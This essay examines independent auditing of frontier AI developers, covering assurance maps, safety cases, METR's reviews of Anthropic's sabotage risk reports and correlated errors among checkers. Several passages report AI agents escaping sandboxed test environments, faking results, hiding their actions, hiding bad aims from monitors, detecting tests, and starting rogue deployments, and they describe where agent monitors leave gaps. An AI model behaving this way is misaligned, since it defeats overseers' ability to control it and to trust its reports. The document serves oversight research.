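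Federal bank regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks year-round. The law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators can then fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to change its practices. They keep most of their findings secret because news of a problem could cause a run on the bank, but officials who have seen the evidence can still act on it.

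The UK AI Security Institute has technical skill but depends on developers' consent. Brundage and colleagues put its technical staff at over 100 and its annual funding at £66 million, which makes it larger than METR or Apollo Research. It has no legal right to demand a model, enter an office or stop a release, so if a developer declined to show it the logs of an internal agent, it could only ask again or complain.

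Legal powers would change each stage of the monitoring example. An inspector could demand the computing records on the day a question arose, and employees who lied or destroyed files would risk prosecution. If the inspector found unmonitored agents, the regulator could order the developer to stop them until it fixed the problem. A private auditor could only report the problem and hope that the board, the customers or the press acted on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, likewise says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

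Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to government inspectors. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists, and they worry about putting too much power over AI in one place, where officials could use an inspection to pursue a political grudge. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage adds that requiring government approval before each release would rarely, if ever, be the right approach for AI. Government inspectors wouldn't necessarily need that power, though, just as bank examiners don't approve every loan.

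Legal powers also do no good unless officials use them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the resident inspectors at the site had missed the danger. The NRC's own inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant delay a safety shutdown partly to spare its owner the cost. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that they had not pushed hard enough for fixes.

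Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on financial auditing. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that sets rules for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. A similar body for AI could repeat some audits to see whether a second team reached the same result, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the AI auditors. This is the right question, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Supervision of this kind would make auditors more reliable, but a legislature would have to separately give them the right of access to developers that refused to let them in.

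### Too few auditors and no settled standard

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If every developer had asked for audits at the highest levels, there would not have been enough people to do them. Many other experts hold shares in AI companies, which makes them poor candidates to lead an audit.

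The paper argues that broad coverage at the lower levels is still within reach. Large accounting and testing firms could lead audits and hire specialists in biology or model deception. University researchers could do the technical work part-time. A formal accreditation scheme would let newcomers start with narrow tasks. Product safety is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since demand for independent testing created a large industry of laboratories, but that took decades. If a legislature required audits faster than people could learn to do them, developers would probably get cheap, shallow ones, which is an outcome Brundage worries about.

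The auditors also lack an agreed standard to apply. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum terms for independence, access and disclosure. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a much more detailed gold standard. California's governor has asked experts to advise him by November 2026 on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

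A detailed standard might also go out of date quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing an audit's goals and letting its methods change. For the agent monitor, the fixed goal might be that no agent can take a serious action unobserved, and auditors would decide each year how to test that. This would give auditors a lot of discretion, and developers might look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Poor agreement would suggest that the standard was too loose.

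None of this justifies leaving the work to insiders. A developer's own staff have no settled standard either, and outsiders can't see how those staff resolve doubtful cases. The shortage is a reason to ask first for a few thorough audits of the most advanced developers, because the field would probably learn more from those than from dozens of brief ones.

### Leaks and cost

Defenders of in-house checking worry that every outsider is another possible leak. Companies already take this risk with financial auditors, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. Brundage and colleagues would use many of the same precautions, such as background checks, company laptops and rooms from which nobody can remove files. They would also divide the most sensitive material among several people. Dividing it protects secrets but brings back the danger of abstraction errors, because no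 one may see enough to notice that two reassuring pieces of evidence don't fit together. Someone therefore has to be responsible for checking the evidence as a whole.

Technology may eventually reduce the conflict between secrecy and access. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the tests. So far they have used it only on small models that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs could also help, because they let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they need far too much computing power for routine use on frontier models.

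Confidentiality rules can also deter employees from legitimate contact with auditors. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. An auditor who relies on interviews needs all staff to have a written rule on what they may disclose and to whom.

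Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Annual AAL-2 audits of ten developers would therefore cost at least $10 million a year. Companies that train frontier models could afford this, though the estimates may leave out much of the time their engineers would spend answering questions. A more serious concern is that only careful developers will pay for audits if they remain voluntary.

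### Audits as ritual

An audit might also leave people more confident than they should be. The accounting scholar Michael Power made the classic version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes how audits spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power observed that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality and keeps the right records. Organisations respond by producing work that is easy to audit, whether or not it is good. Some have a separate office satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before. Others let the audit distort the work, as when staff spend their time on whatever the auditors count.

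In Power's account, audits then become rituals that reassure people but seldom produce evidence that they work. After a scandal, people usually demand more auditing instead of questioning whether auditing was the right tool.

This could happen with the agent monitor. The developer might create a register of agents, a committee to approve it and a dashboard that shows 100% coverage. Each quarter the auditor would confirm that the committee had met and the dashboard was green, but engineers who found registration tedious would run experiments without registering their agents. The auditor's certificate would be accurate about the paperwork, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the developer's model would take it to mean that the company had its agents under control.

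Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger, which financial auditors call the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Even after the post-Enron reforms, government-backed inspections of audit firms kept finding box-ticking that could miss serious problems. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to state in every report the level of assurance, what the audit left out and the reasoning behind its conclusions. A certificate would lapse when the developer made an important change, such as giving its agents a new tool.

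These measures would help careful readers. Others may remember only that the company passed, and "AAL-1" could easily become a badge on a sales page, where few customers would know it is the lowest of the four grades. Companies could also point to a certificate when a journalist or legislator asked for more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Too few AI audits exist so far to show how often this will happen.

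Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits that examine only an organisation's own controls. An auditor can also test directly whether the safeguards work, as hackers hired to attack company networks already do. To test the monitor, the auditor could sit at an ordinary researcher's desk, start an unregistered agent with a harmless but suspicious task, and see whether anyone notices. This might take an afternoon, and the developer could fail it more easily than a check on whether a committee met. If the developer refused the test without a good reason, the auditor should say so in the report and, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

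## The case for judging all the assurance together

A hospital that lets an AI agent handle its records is exposed to any fault that all the checks on that agent missed, and it doesn't matter to the hospital whether the developer's staff, a contractor or a nonprofit could have caught it. People who want to judge all the checks together argue that the remaining risk depends on what all the parties cover between them and how well they do it, so it makes little sense to grade a developer on one party's work.

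Judging a developer by only one party's work can make it look worse or better than it is. A developer with eight safety researchers may seem careless to anyone who ignores the security firm and outside evaluators it uses. Outsiders may rightly praise a rival's public chatbot, but that praise can draw attention away from weak internal safety work.

Judging all the assurance together takes more work than judging one party. Large companies in other industries have tried this for years, and auditors have written rules for parts of it.

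### Combined assurance

The practice is usually called combined assurance, a term from South Africa's King reports, a series of corporate governance codes named after the judge Mervyn King. Under King III (2009), audit committees were expected to coordinate all the assurance their companies received. Without coordination, several groups of checkers may ask one department the same questions while nobody checks another.

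King IV (2016) counts managers who own a risk, specialist risk staff, internal auditors, external auditors and government inspectors as providers of assurance. Under the code, the board should consider whether all of them, taken together, support an effective control environment and reliable information. The code sets no ratio of internal to external work, so a board could follow it with a large or small internal audit team, provided the board could explain why the combined assurance was adequate.

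Internal auditors often draw an assurance map to help the board judge all the assurance together. In the simplest version, each row is a risk or a claim, each column is a party that does checks, and each cell records what that party did. If a row is empty, no party has checked that risk or claim, while a crowded row may mean that some checks are duplicated. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body behind the three lines model, now requires heads of internal audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and to consider relying on their work.

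King's committee wrote for boards, however, and a board can keep its assurance map private. Customers and regulators benefit from combined assurance at an AI developer only if someone shows them enough of the result.

### Before relying on someone else's check

A mark in a cell is only as reliable as the check behind it. Financial auditors face this problem whenever they use work they didn't do, and two international standards cover how they should handle it.

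Under ISA 610, external auditors can use the work of a company's internal auditors only after finding that the internal auditors are competent, work systematically with quality control, and hold a position in the company that lets them be objective. The external auditors must still repeat some of that work, and they should do more themselves where the risk is high or the question calls for a lot of judgement. They remain solely responsible for their opinion.

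ISA 600 applies when one firm audits a corporate group and other auditors examine some of its subsidiaries. The group auditor has to direct and review their work and allow for aggregation risk, the chance that errors too small to matter in each subsidiary add up to a large one. Group auditors therefore set a stricter limit on errors in each subsidiary than in the group as a whole.

Before the Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, one of its subsidiaries in the Cayman Islands claimed to have nearly €4 billion in a Bank of America account that did not exist. Grant Thornton, which audited the subsidiary, had accepted a forged letter from the bank. Deloitte, which audited the group, relied on Grant Thornton's work, so the second check added little.

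The same precautions suit AI. Before an outside evaluator relies on a contractor's test of an agent monitor, for example, it should establish:

- who did the test, what they know about monitors, and who could have overruled them;
- which version of the model and monitor they tested, with what permissions, and what has changed since;
- what they left out, including anything the developer wouldn't let them see;
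- what the raw results were, including abandoned runs, and whether a repeated sample gives the same answer.

METR describes doing some of this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about the model's written reasoning. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing about them, which makes its reasoning much less useful as evidence. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

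METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model. One interview is weak support for a long list of answers, but the corrected answer shows that it is useful to ask for the evidence behind a statement.

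### A map for an invented developer

Suppose a developer makes ten safety claims about a new model and the agents that run on it. The developer's staff have checked all ten, contractors four, outside evaluators three, and a government institute two.

| Claim | Staff | Contractors | Outside evaluators | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons | Written questions | Trial with students | Tests by biologists | Tests by biologists |
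| 2. Safeguards withstand determined users | Automated attacks | Two-week attack | Attacks of their own design | – |
| 3. The model can't carry out a major cyberattack alone | Hacking exercises | – | – | Attack on a simulated network |
| 4. The model has no dangerous hidden aims | Staged temptations | – | Staged temptations; reading of its reasoning | – |
| 5. The monitor covers every internal agent | Comparison with a register | – | – | – |
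| 6. The monitor catches most harmful actions | Planted actions | Planted actions | – | – |
| 7. Someone acts on serious flags in time | Response records | – | – | – |
| 8. Thieves can't copy the model's weights | Security review | Attempted break-in | – | – |
| 9. Training doesn't reward cheating | Scan of training tasks | – | – | – |
| 10. The company follows its own release rules | Signed checklist | – | – | – |

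The table contains 10 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 19 checks, nearly two per claim. The contractors worked under the developer's direction, so only the outside evaluators and the institute count as independent. Together they did five checks, but both examined claim 1, so 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 claims had an independent check. For the other six, readers must rely on the developer's staff or its contractors.

The four independently checked claims all concern the model. The other six are mostly about what happens inside the company, the area where Brundage and colleagues found outside assessment weakest at the end of 2025. The company could truthfully announce five independent evaluations in a press release without mentioning that nobody independent had looked at the monitor.

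The developer can also use the map to decide what to do next. Another outside biology test would raise the number of checks to 20 but leave only four claims independently checked. If an outsider instead spent an afternoon starting an unregistered agent to see whether the monitor noticed, a fifth claim would have some independent evidence. If a rival's staff checked ten claims and its only outside evaluator checked six, the rival would have 16 checks, three fewer than this developer, but two more independently checked claims.

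Overlap can still be worthwhile. A mistake about biological weapons could be disastrous, so it may be sensible to have a second team check claim 1, provided that team wouldn't make the same mistake as the first.

Claims 5, 6 and 7 form a chain, so the developer should judge them together. Suppose the monitor covers 80% of what the agents do and catches 90% of the harmful actions it sees, and staff respond in time to 90% of those. If harmful actions are no more common in the unmonitored part, the developer stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 of them, or about 65%. Three teams could each report a respectable number while more than a third of harmful actions succeeded. This is much the same problem as aggregation risk in a corporate group.

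Coverage can be far lower than 80%. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to closer to 100%. If the invented developer's coverage fell to 10% and its other two figures stayed the same, it would stop about 8% of harmful actions. The 8% figure isn't an estimate of Anthropic's risk, because Anthropic had other safeguards, but it shows how little a very accurate monitor can achieve when it covers only a small part of the work.

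### Safety cases

A safety case explains why the results of all the checks, taken together, are good reason to believe the system is safe enough, which a map of who checked what does not do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them.

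Britain's offshore oil industry is a well-known example. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that every operator give the regulator a written argument that its installation was safe. Each operator had to identify the ways people might die on its own platform and explain why its precautions were adequate, rather than only follow a general list of rules.

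The invented developer's main claim might be that its internal agents won't cause serious harm. It could argue that the model has no dangerous aims, which is claim 4, or that staff would stop a harmful action in time, which requires claims 5, 6 and 7 all to be true. A reviewer could then ask whether the main claim would still hold if the tests for hidden aims were wrong. It may hold if the monitor works well, but it may not if 20% of agents run unmonitored. The developer should also include evidence against its claims, such as a test in which the model cheated, and explain why the conclusion still holds.

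Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks hard about safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the work had left many of the hazards open or unclassified, that people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that QinetiQ had not checked the work properly. The three organisations missed a fire hazard that had been there for years.

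OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A developer can test a finished model before release, but a safety case for training has to be made before the model exists. It would have to rest more on predictions of what the model will be able to do, on containment of the training system, and on rules for stopping the run. Waiting until release to make the case can be too late. Claude models have got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

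### How METR judged Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic's reports on sabotage come close to being safety cases, because they start from a conclusion about risk and set out the claims that support it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of sabotage that leads to catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by other members of its staff and one by METR.

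METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning, and Anthropic made many changes before publication. METR's earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR's main remaining worry was that a model might learn to hide bad aims without ever writing out a plan that a monitor could read.

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, went through the same process in February and March 2026. Anthropic described eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of its successors. It also made four general claims about why this was unlikely. METR read an unredacted version and asked more than two dozen questions. It then rated each claim separately on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed.

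METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with three of the four general claims. It was uncertain about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. Models can often tell that a staged temptation is artificial, and may behave better because of it. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

Anthropic's case relied on the same tests for three of the eight routes to catastrophe, so that doubt led METR to mark down the reasoning on all three. A reader who saw eight separate assessments of low risk might have taken them for eight independent reasons for confidence.

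METR also noticed that Anthropic's 2026 report left out an assumption it had listed in 2025, that no other major developer was using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The argument that Claude wouldn't sabotage research at other AI companies depended partly on this assumption. An assurance map based on the 2026 report would have had no row for it, so the gap wouldn't have been visible even with every row filled in.

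Some of the evidence was weaker than its summary suggested. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better tools could, within three months, enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone at the company followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

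In May, METR was harsher about a different report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

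These reviews support judging all the assurance together. In May, METR combined Anthropic's evidence with its own and with experience since release, and reached a conclusion that Anthropic's report could not justify by itself. METR also told readers that the report was inadequate, so Anthropic had to improve its argument even though METR thought the conclusion was right.

However, a few weeks or months without incident after a model's release are weak evidence against rare disasters, and that evidence applies only to that model. In an updated review, METR (2026) noted that neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's own assessment applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

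### An assessment of four companies

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR made its own argument instead of reviewing a developer's. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR grouped the evidence into means (capability tests), motive (past misbehaviour) and opportunity (the companies' security and monitoring).

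No single kind of evidence could have settled the question, because a model would need both the ability and the propensity to escape. METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies, their published system cards, and an exercise in which someone working inside Anthropic attacked the company's defences. It also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had broken out of restricted environments or faked results, and some had tried to hide what they had done.

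METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but it did not think they could make one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down. It expected them to become substantially better at this within months.

Readers learned more from the exercise about the industry than about any one company. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the four companies, so a customer couldn't use the public report to decide whose agents were under better control. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering points that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. These were reasonable compromises for a first attempt, but a regular assessment should let readers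 tell a strong developer from a weak one.

METR's later work at Anthropic showed how much a public document can leave out. METR compared the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

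### What a measure of the total would have to capture

Legislators, investors and journalists would like something simpler than a forty-page argument. Several measures are available, and each misses something important.

Headcount is the easiest measure to report. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the documentary *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus specifically on AI safety. The safety figure seems inconsistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimate that a few hundred people work in independent assessment alone, unless the two count different things. The film's figures can support a complaint about priorities, but a customer can't use them to judge whether a developer's monitor works. A count of a developer's staff also combines builders with testers and omits contractors and outside evaluators.

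A spending total at least includes money that goes to outsiders. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year each. The money may go to safeguards, research, computing power or tests, and the total doesn't show how it is split. Cost is also a poor guide to what a check is worth. The afternoon test with an unregistered agent would cost almost nothing and could uncover a serious gap that a million-dollar study of the public model didn't cover.

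Judging assurance by the number of tests rewards developers for repeating the popular ones. By late September 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 evaluation reports going back to March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. All 15 concern what models can do autonomously. They are valuable on that question, but another 15 like them would provide little evidence about whether anyone could steal the model weights.

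Counting the claims that an independent party has checked is better, because it exposes the empty rows. The invented developer would score 4 out of 10, but it could raise that score without doing any work. If it split claim 4, about hidden aims, into five narrower claims that the same outside test already covered, 8 of its 14 claims would be independently checked, and its score would rise from 40% to 57%. A developer could also leave out an awkward claim.

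Counting claims also gives an old or shallow check the same weight as a recent, thorough one. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The discovery led it to revise an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those months, an assurance map might have shown the safeguard as working.

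Public scorecards try to judge all the assurance together. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas, based mostly on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall. No company received higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than people.

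The index lets outsiders compare companies, which METR's report avoided doing, and a bad grade may push companies to publish more. But the panel can't see an unregistered agent or read an unpublished incident report. A secretive developer with good defences could therefore score worse than a more open one with weaker defences.

### Why the whole need not be one score

The C+ grades also show that any overall mark is dangerous because strength in one area can offset a gap in another. Suppose someone scores each of the invented developer's ten claims out of 10, giving a 1 to claim 8, that thieves can't copy the weights, and a 9 to each of the others. The average would be a safe-sounding 8.2 even though thieves who copied the weights could run the model without its filters or monitor, so those safeguards would protect nobody from them.

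People who insist on independent outside scrutiny have particular reason to worry about judging all the assurance together, because a developer could always use one kind of assurance to excuse the lack of another. For example, a developer that refused outsiders access to its internal agents could claim that its total assurance was still high because it had a large safety team.

Total assurance can be presented as a map instead of a number. The map is complete if it includes every party and every important claim, and readers can assess it row by row. METR gave Anthropic separate ratings for each claim and each route to catastrophe, along with an overall view of the risk. Anyone who disagreed with the overall view could find the claim that METR doubted and decide how much it mattered.

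A board still has to decide whether to release a model, and it can set a minimum level of assurance for each claim instead of calculating an average. For example, it might require a recent check on every claim by someone who didn't build the safeguard, and an independent check wherever a failure would be impossible to undo. Stolen weights can't be taken back, so the hypothetical developer would have to delay release until an independent party had tested its security, however good its biology results were. People would still disagree about which failures are impossible to undo.

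A good safety case shows which strengths can make up for which weaknesses. Doubts about hidden aims matter less if a reliable monitor covers every agent, because the monitor is partly meant to catch models with such aims. Biology tests can't make up for weak security because they have nothing to do with theft, but averaging the results would treat the two cases alike.

Whoever chooses the rows therefore has a lot of influence. A developer that draws its own map will tend to list the claims it has thought about, and may leave out the ones it would rather not test. An outside reviewer should be able to add a row and leave it visibly empty until somebody does the check.

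## Whether more checkers mean more assurance

Suppose a developer's own team misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, and an outside team misses it 30% of the time. If the two teams' misses are independent, both miss the flaw 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. Adding the outside team therefore cuts the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to 6%, even though that team is worse at finding it.

Two teams' misses are independent when one team missing a flaw makes the other no more or less likely to miss it. This is different from independence from the developer. An evaluator can refuse the developer's money, choose its own methods and publish what it likes, and still overlook the same flaws as the developer's staff.

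The correlation r measures how far the misses coincide. It is zero when they are independent, positive when the teams tend to miss the same flaws, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. If the teams' chances of missing a flaw are p and q, the chance that both miss it is:

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

For p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the square root is about 0.18. At r = 0.5, the chance that both teams miss the flaw is therefore about 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.15. When the insiders miss it, the outsiders also miss it about three times in four.

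| Situation | Insiders miss | Outsiders miss | r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders work alone | 20% | – | – | 20% |
| Misses are independent | 20% | 30% | 0 | 6% |
| Teams tend to miss the same flaws | 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |
| The same, and the insiders relax | 35% | 30% | 0.5 | 21% |
| Insiders relax, but misses are independent | 35% | 30% | 0 | 10.5% |
| Outsiders search where insiders don't | 20% | 30% | −0.2 | 2% |

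These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any AI developer.

If the insiders work as carefully as before, adding a second team can't increase the chance of missing the flaw, because the flaw escapes only if both teams miss it. But the insiders may relax because they expect the outsiders to catch their mistakes. At r = 0.5, the benefit of the second team disappears once the insiders' miss rate rises from 20% to about 31%. At 35%, the flaw escapes 21% of the time, slightly more than the 20% when the insiders worked alone.

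Outsiders are most useful when they search where insiders haven't, so they need to know where insiders have looked. An assurance map, like the one for the invented developer's ten claims, can show them the gaps, but not whether two teams that checked the same claim would miss the same flaws.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs failed independently of one another.

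Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

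Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, more than one program failed, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and didn't think the specification was to blame. Using students from two universities didn't solve this, since every shared fault in their preliminary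 analysis involved programs from both.

A second program still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while a pair of programs failed together about 13 times, roughly 50 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been nearly 2,000-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the second program helped.

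Knight and Leveson warned that their finding might not apply to other programs. The programs they studied were short, and most were written by people with little professional experience. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages. According to Shape of Code's calculations, if the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on 6 tests in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The similar totals suggest that the programs failed on many of the same tests whatever the language, although totals alone can't prove it.

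Looking for flaws in an AI system differs from writing a program, but there too, some flaws are probably hard for every checker to find. If an agent misbehaves only on tasks that take days, every team whose tests last an hour will miss it.

### What makes AI checkers fail together

A correlation of 0.5 can come from a single shared weakness. Suppose something prevents both teams from seeing 14% of flaws. Of the other 86%, the insiders miss 7% and the outsiders 19%, independently of each other. Overall, the insiders miss 20% of flaws, the outsiders miss 30%, and about 15% of flaws escape both. A third team with the same weakness could reduce that last figure only to a little over 14%, and no number of further teams with that weakness could bring it below 14%, so the developer would do better to find out why they all miss those flaws.

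If an AI developer's staff and three outside organisations all use the same published benchmark to test a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, none of them will notice an ability that its questions don't cover. Their four results would provide little more evidence than one careful run. The extra runs could still catch a mistake in how the developer ran the test.

Teams may also rely on the same evidence from the developer. If the developer's register of internal agents is incomplete, staff and outsiders who compare the monitor's records with it will both conclude that the monitor covers every agent. The forged bank letter at Parmalat misled two audit firms in much the same way. An outsider can avoid this by starting from a different source, such as the computing records, as long as the developer didn't compile both from the same incomplete data.

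The checkers may be too alike. In a field of only a few hundred people, those who learned the work together and read the same papers probably worry about the same failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus note that programmers with similar training tend to misunderstand a specification in the same way. A bank examiner or an experienced fraud investigator might know less about AI but ask questions that the other checkers would not think of.

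A model that can recognise tests can mislead several good teams at once. If a model with hidden aims behaves well whenever it detects a test, ten different staged temptations may provide little more evidence than one. Teams with different staff, funding and software could all miss those aims, because the model can detect each team's tests. One way to avoid this is to monitor the model's ordinary work, provided the model can't detect when it is being monitored.

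AI analysis tools are the shared weakness that researchers have measured best. An evaluator with 50,000 transcripts of a model's behaviour may use another AI model to pick out the suspicious ones. If the developer's staff use the same tool, both will miss whatever it fails to flag.

Using a tool from a different company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted answers. The main test used ten judges, made from five freely available models that were each given two styles of instructions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. By the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n judges with average correlation r, these ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five. These figures describe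 how precisely the judges' average verdict is known, not the chance that all of them miss something.

More capable models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An evaluator who wants judges with more varied errors may therefore have to accept some weaker ones.

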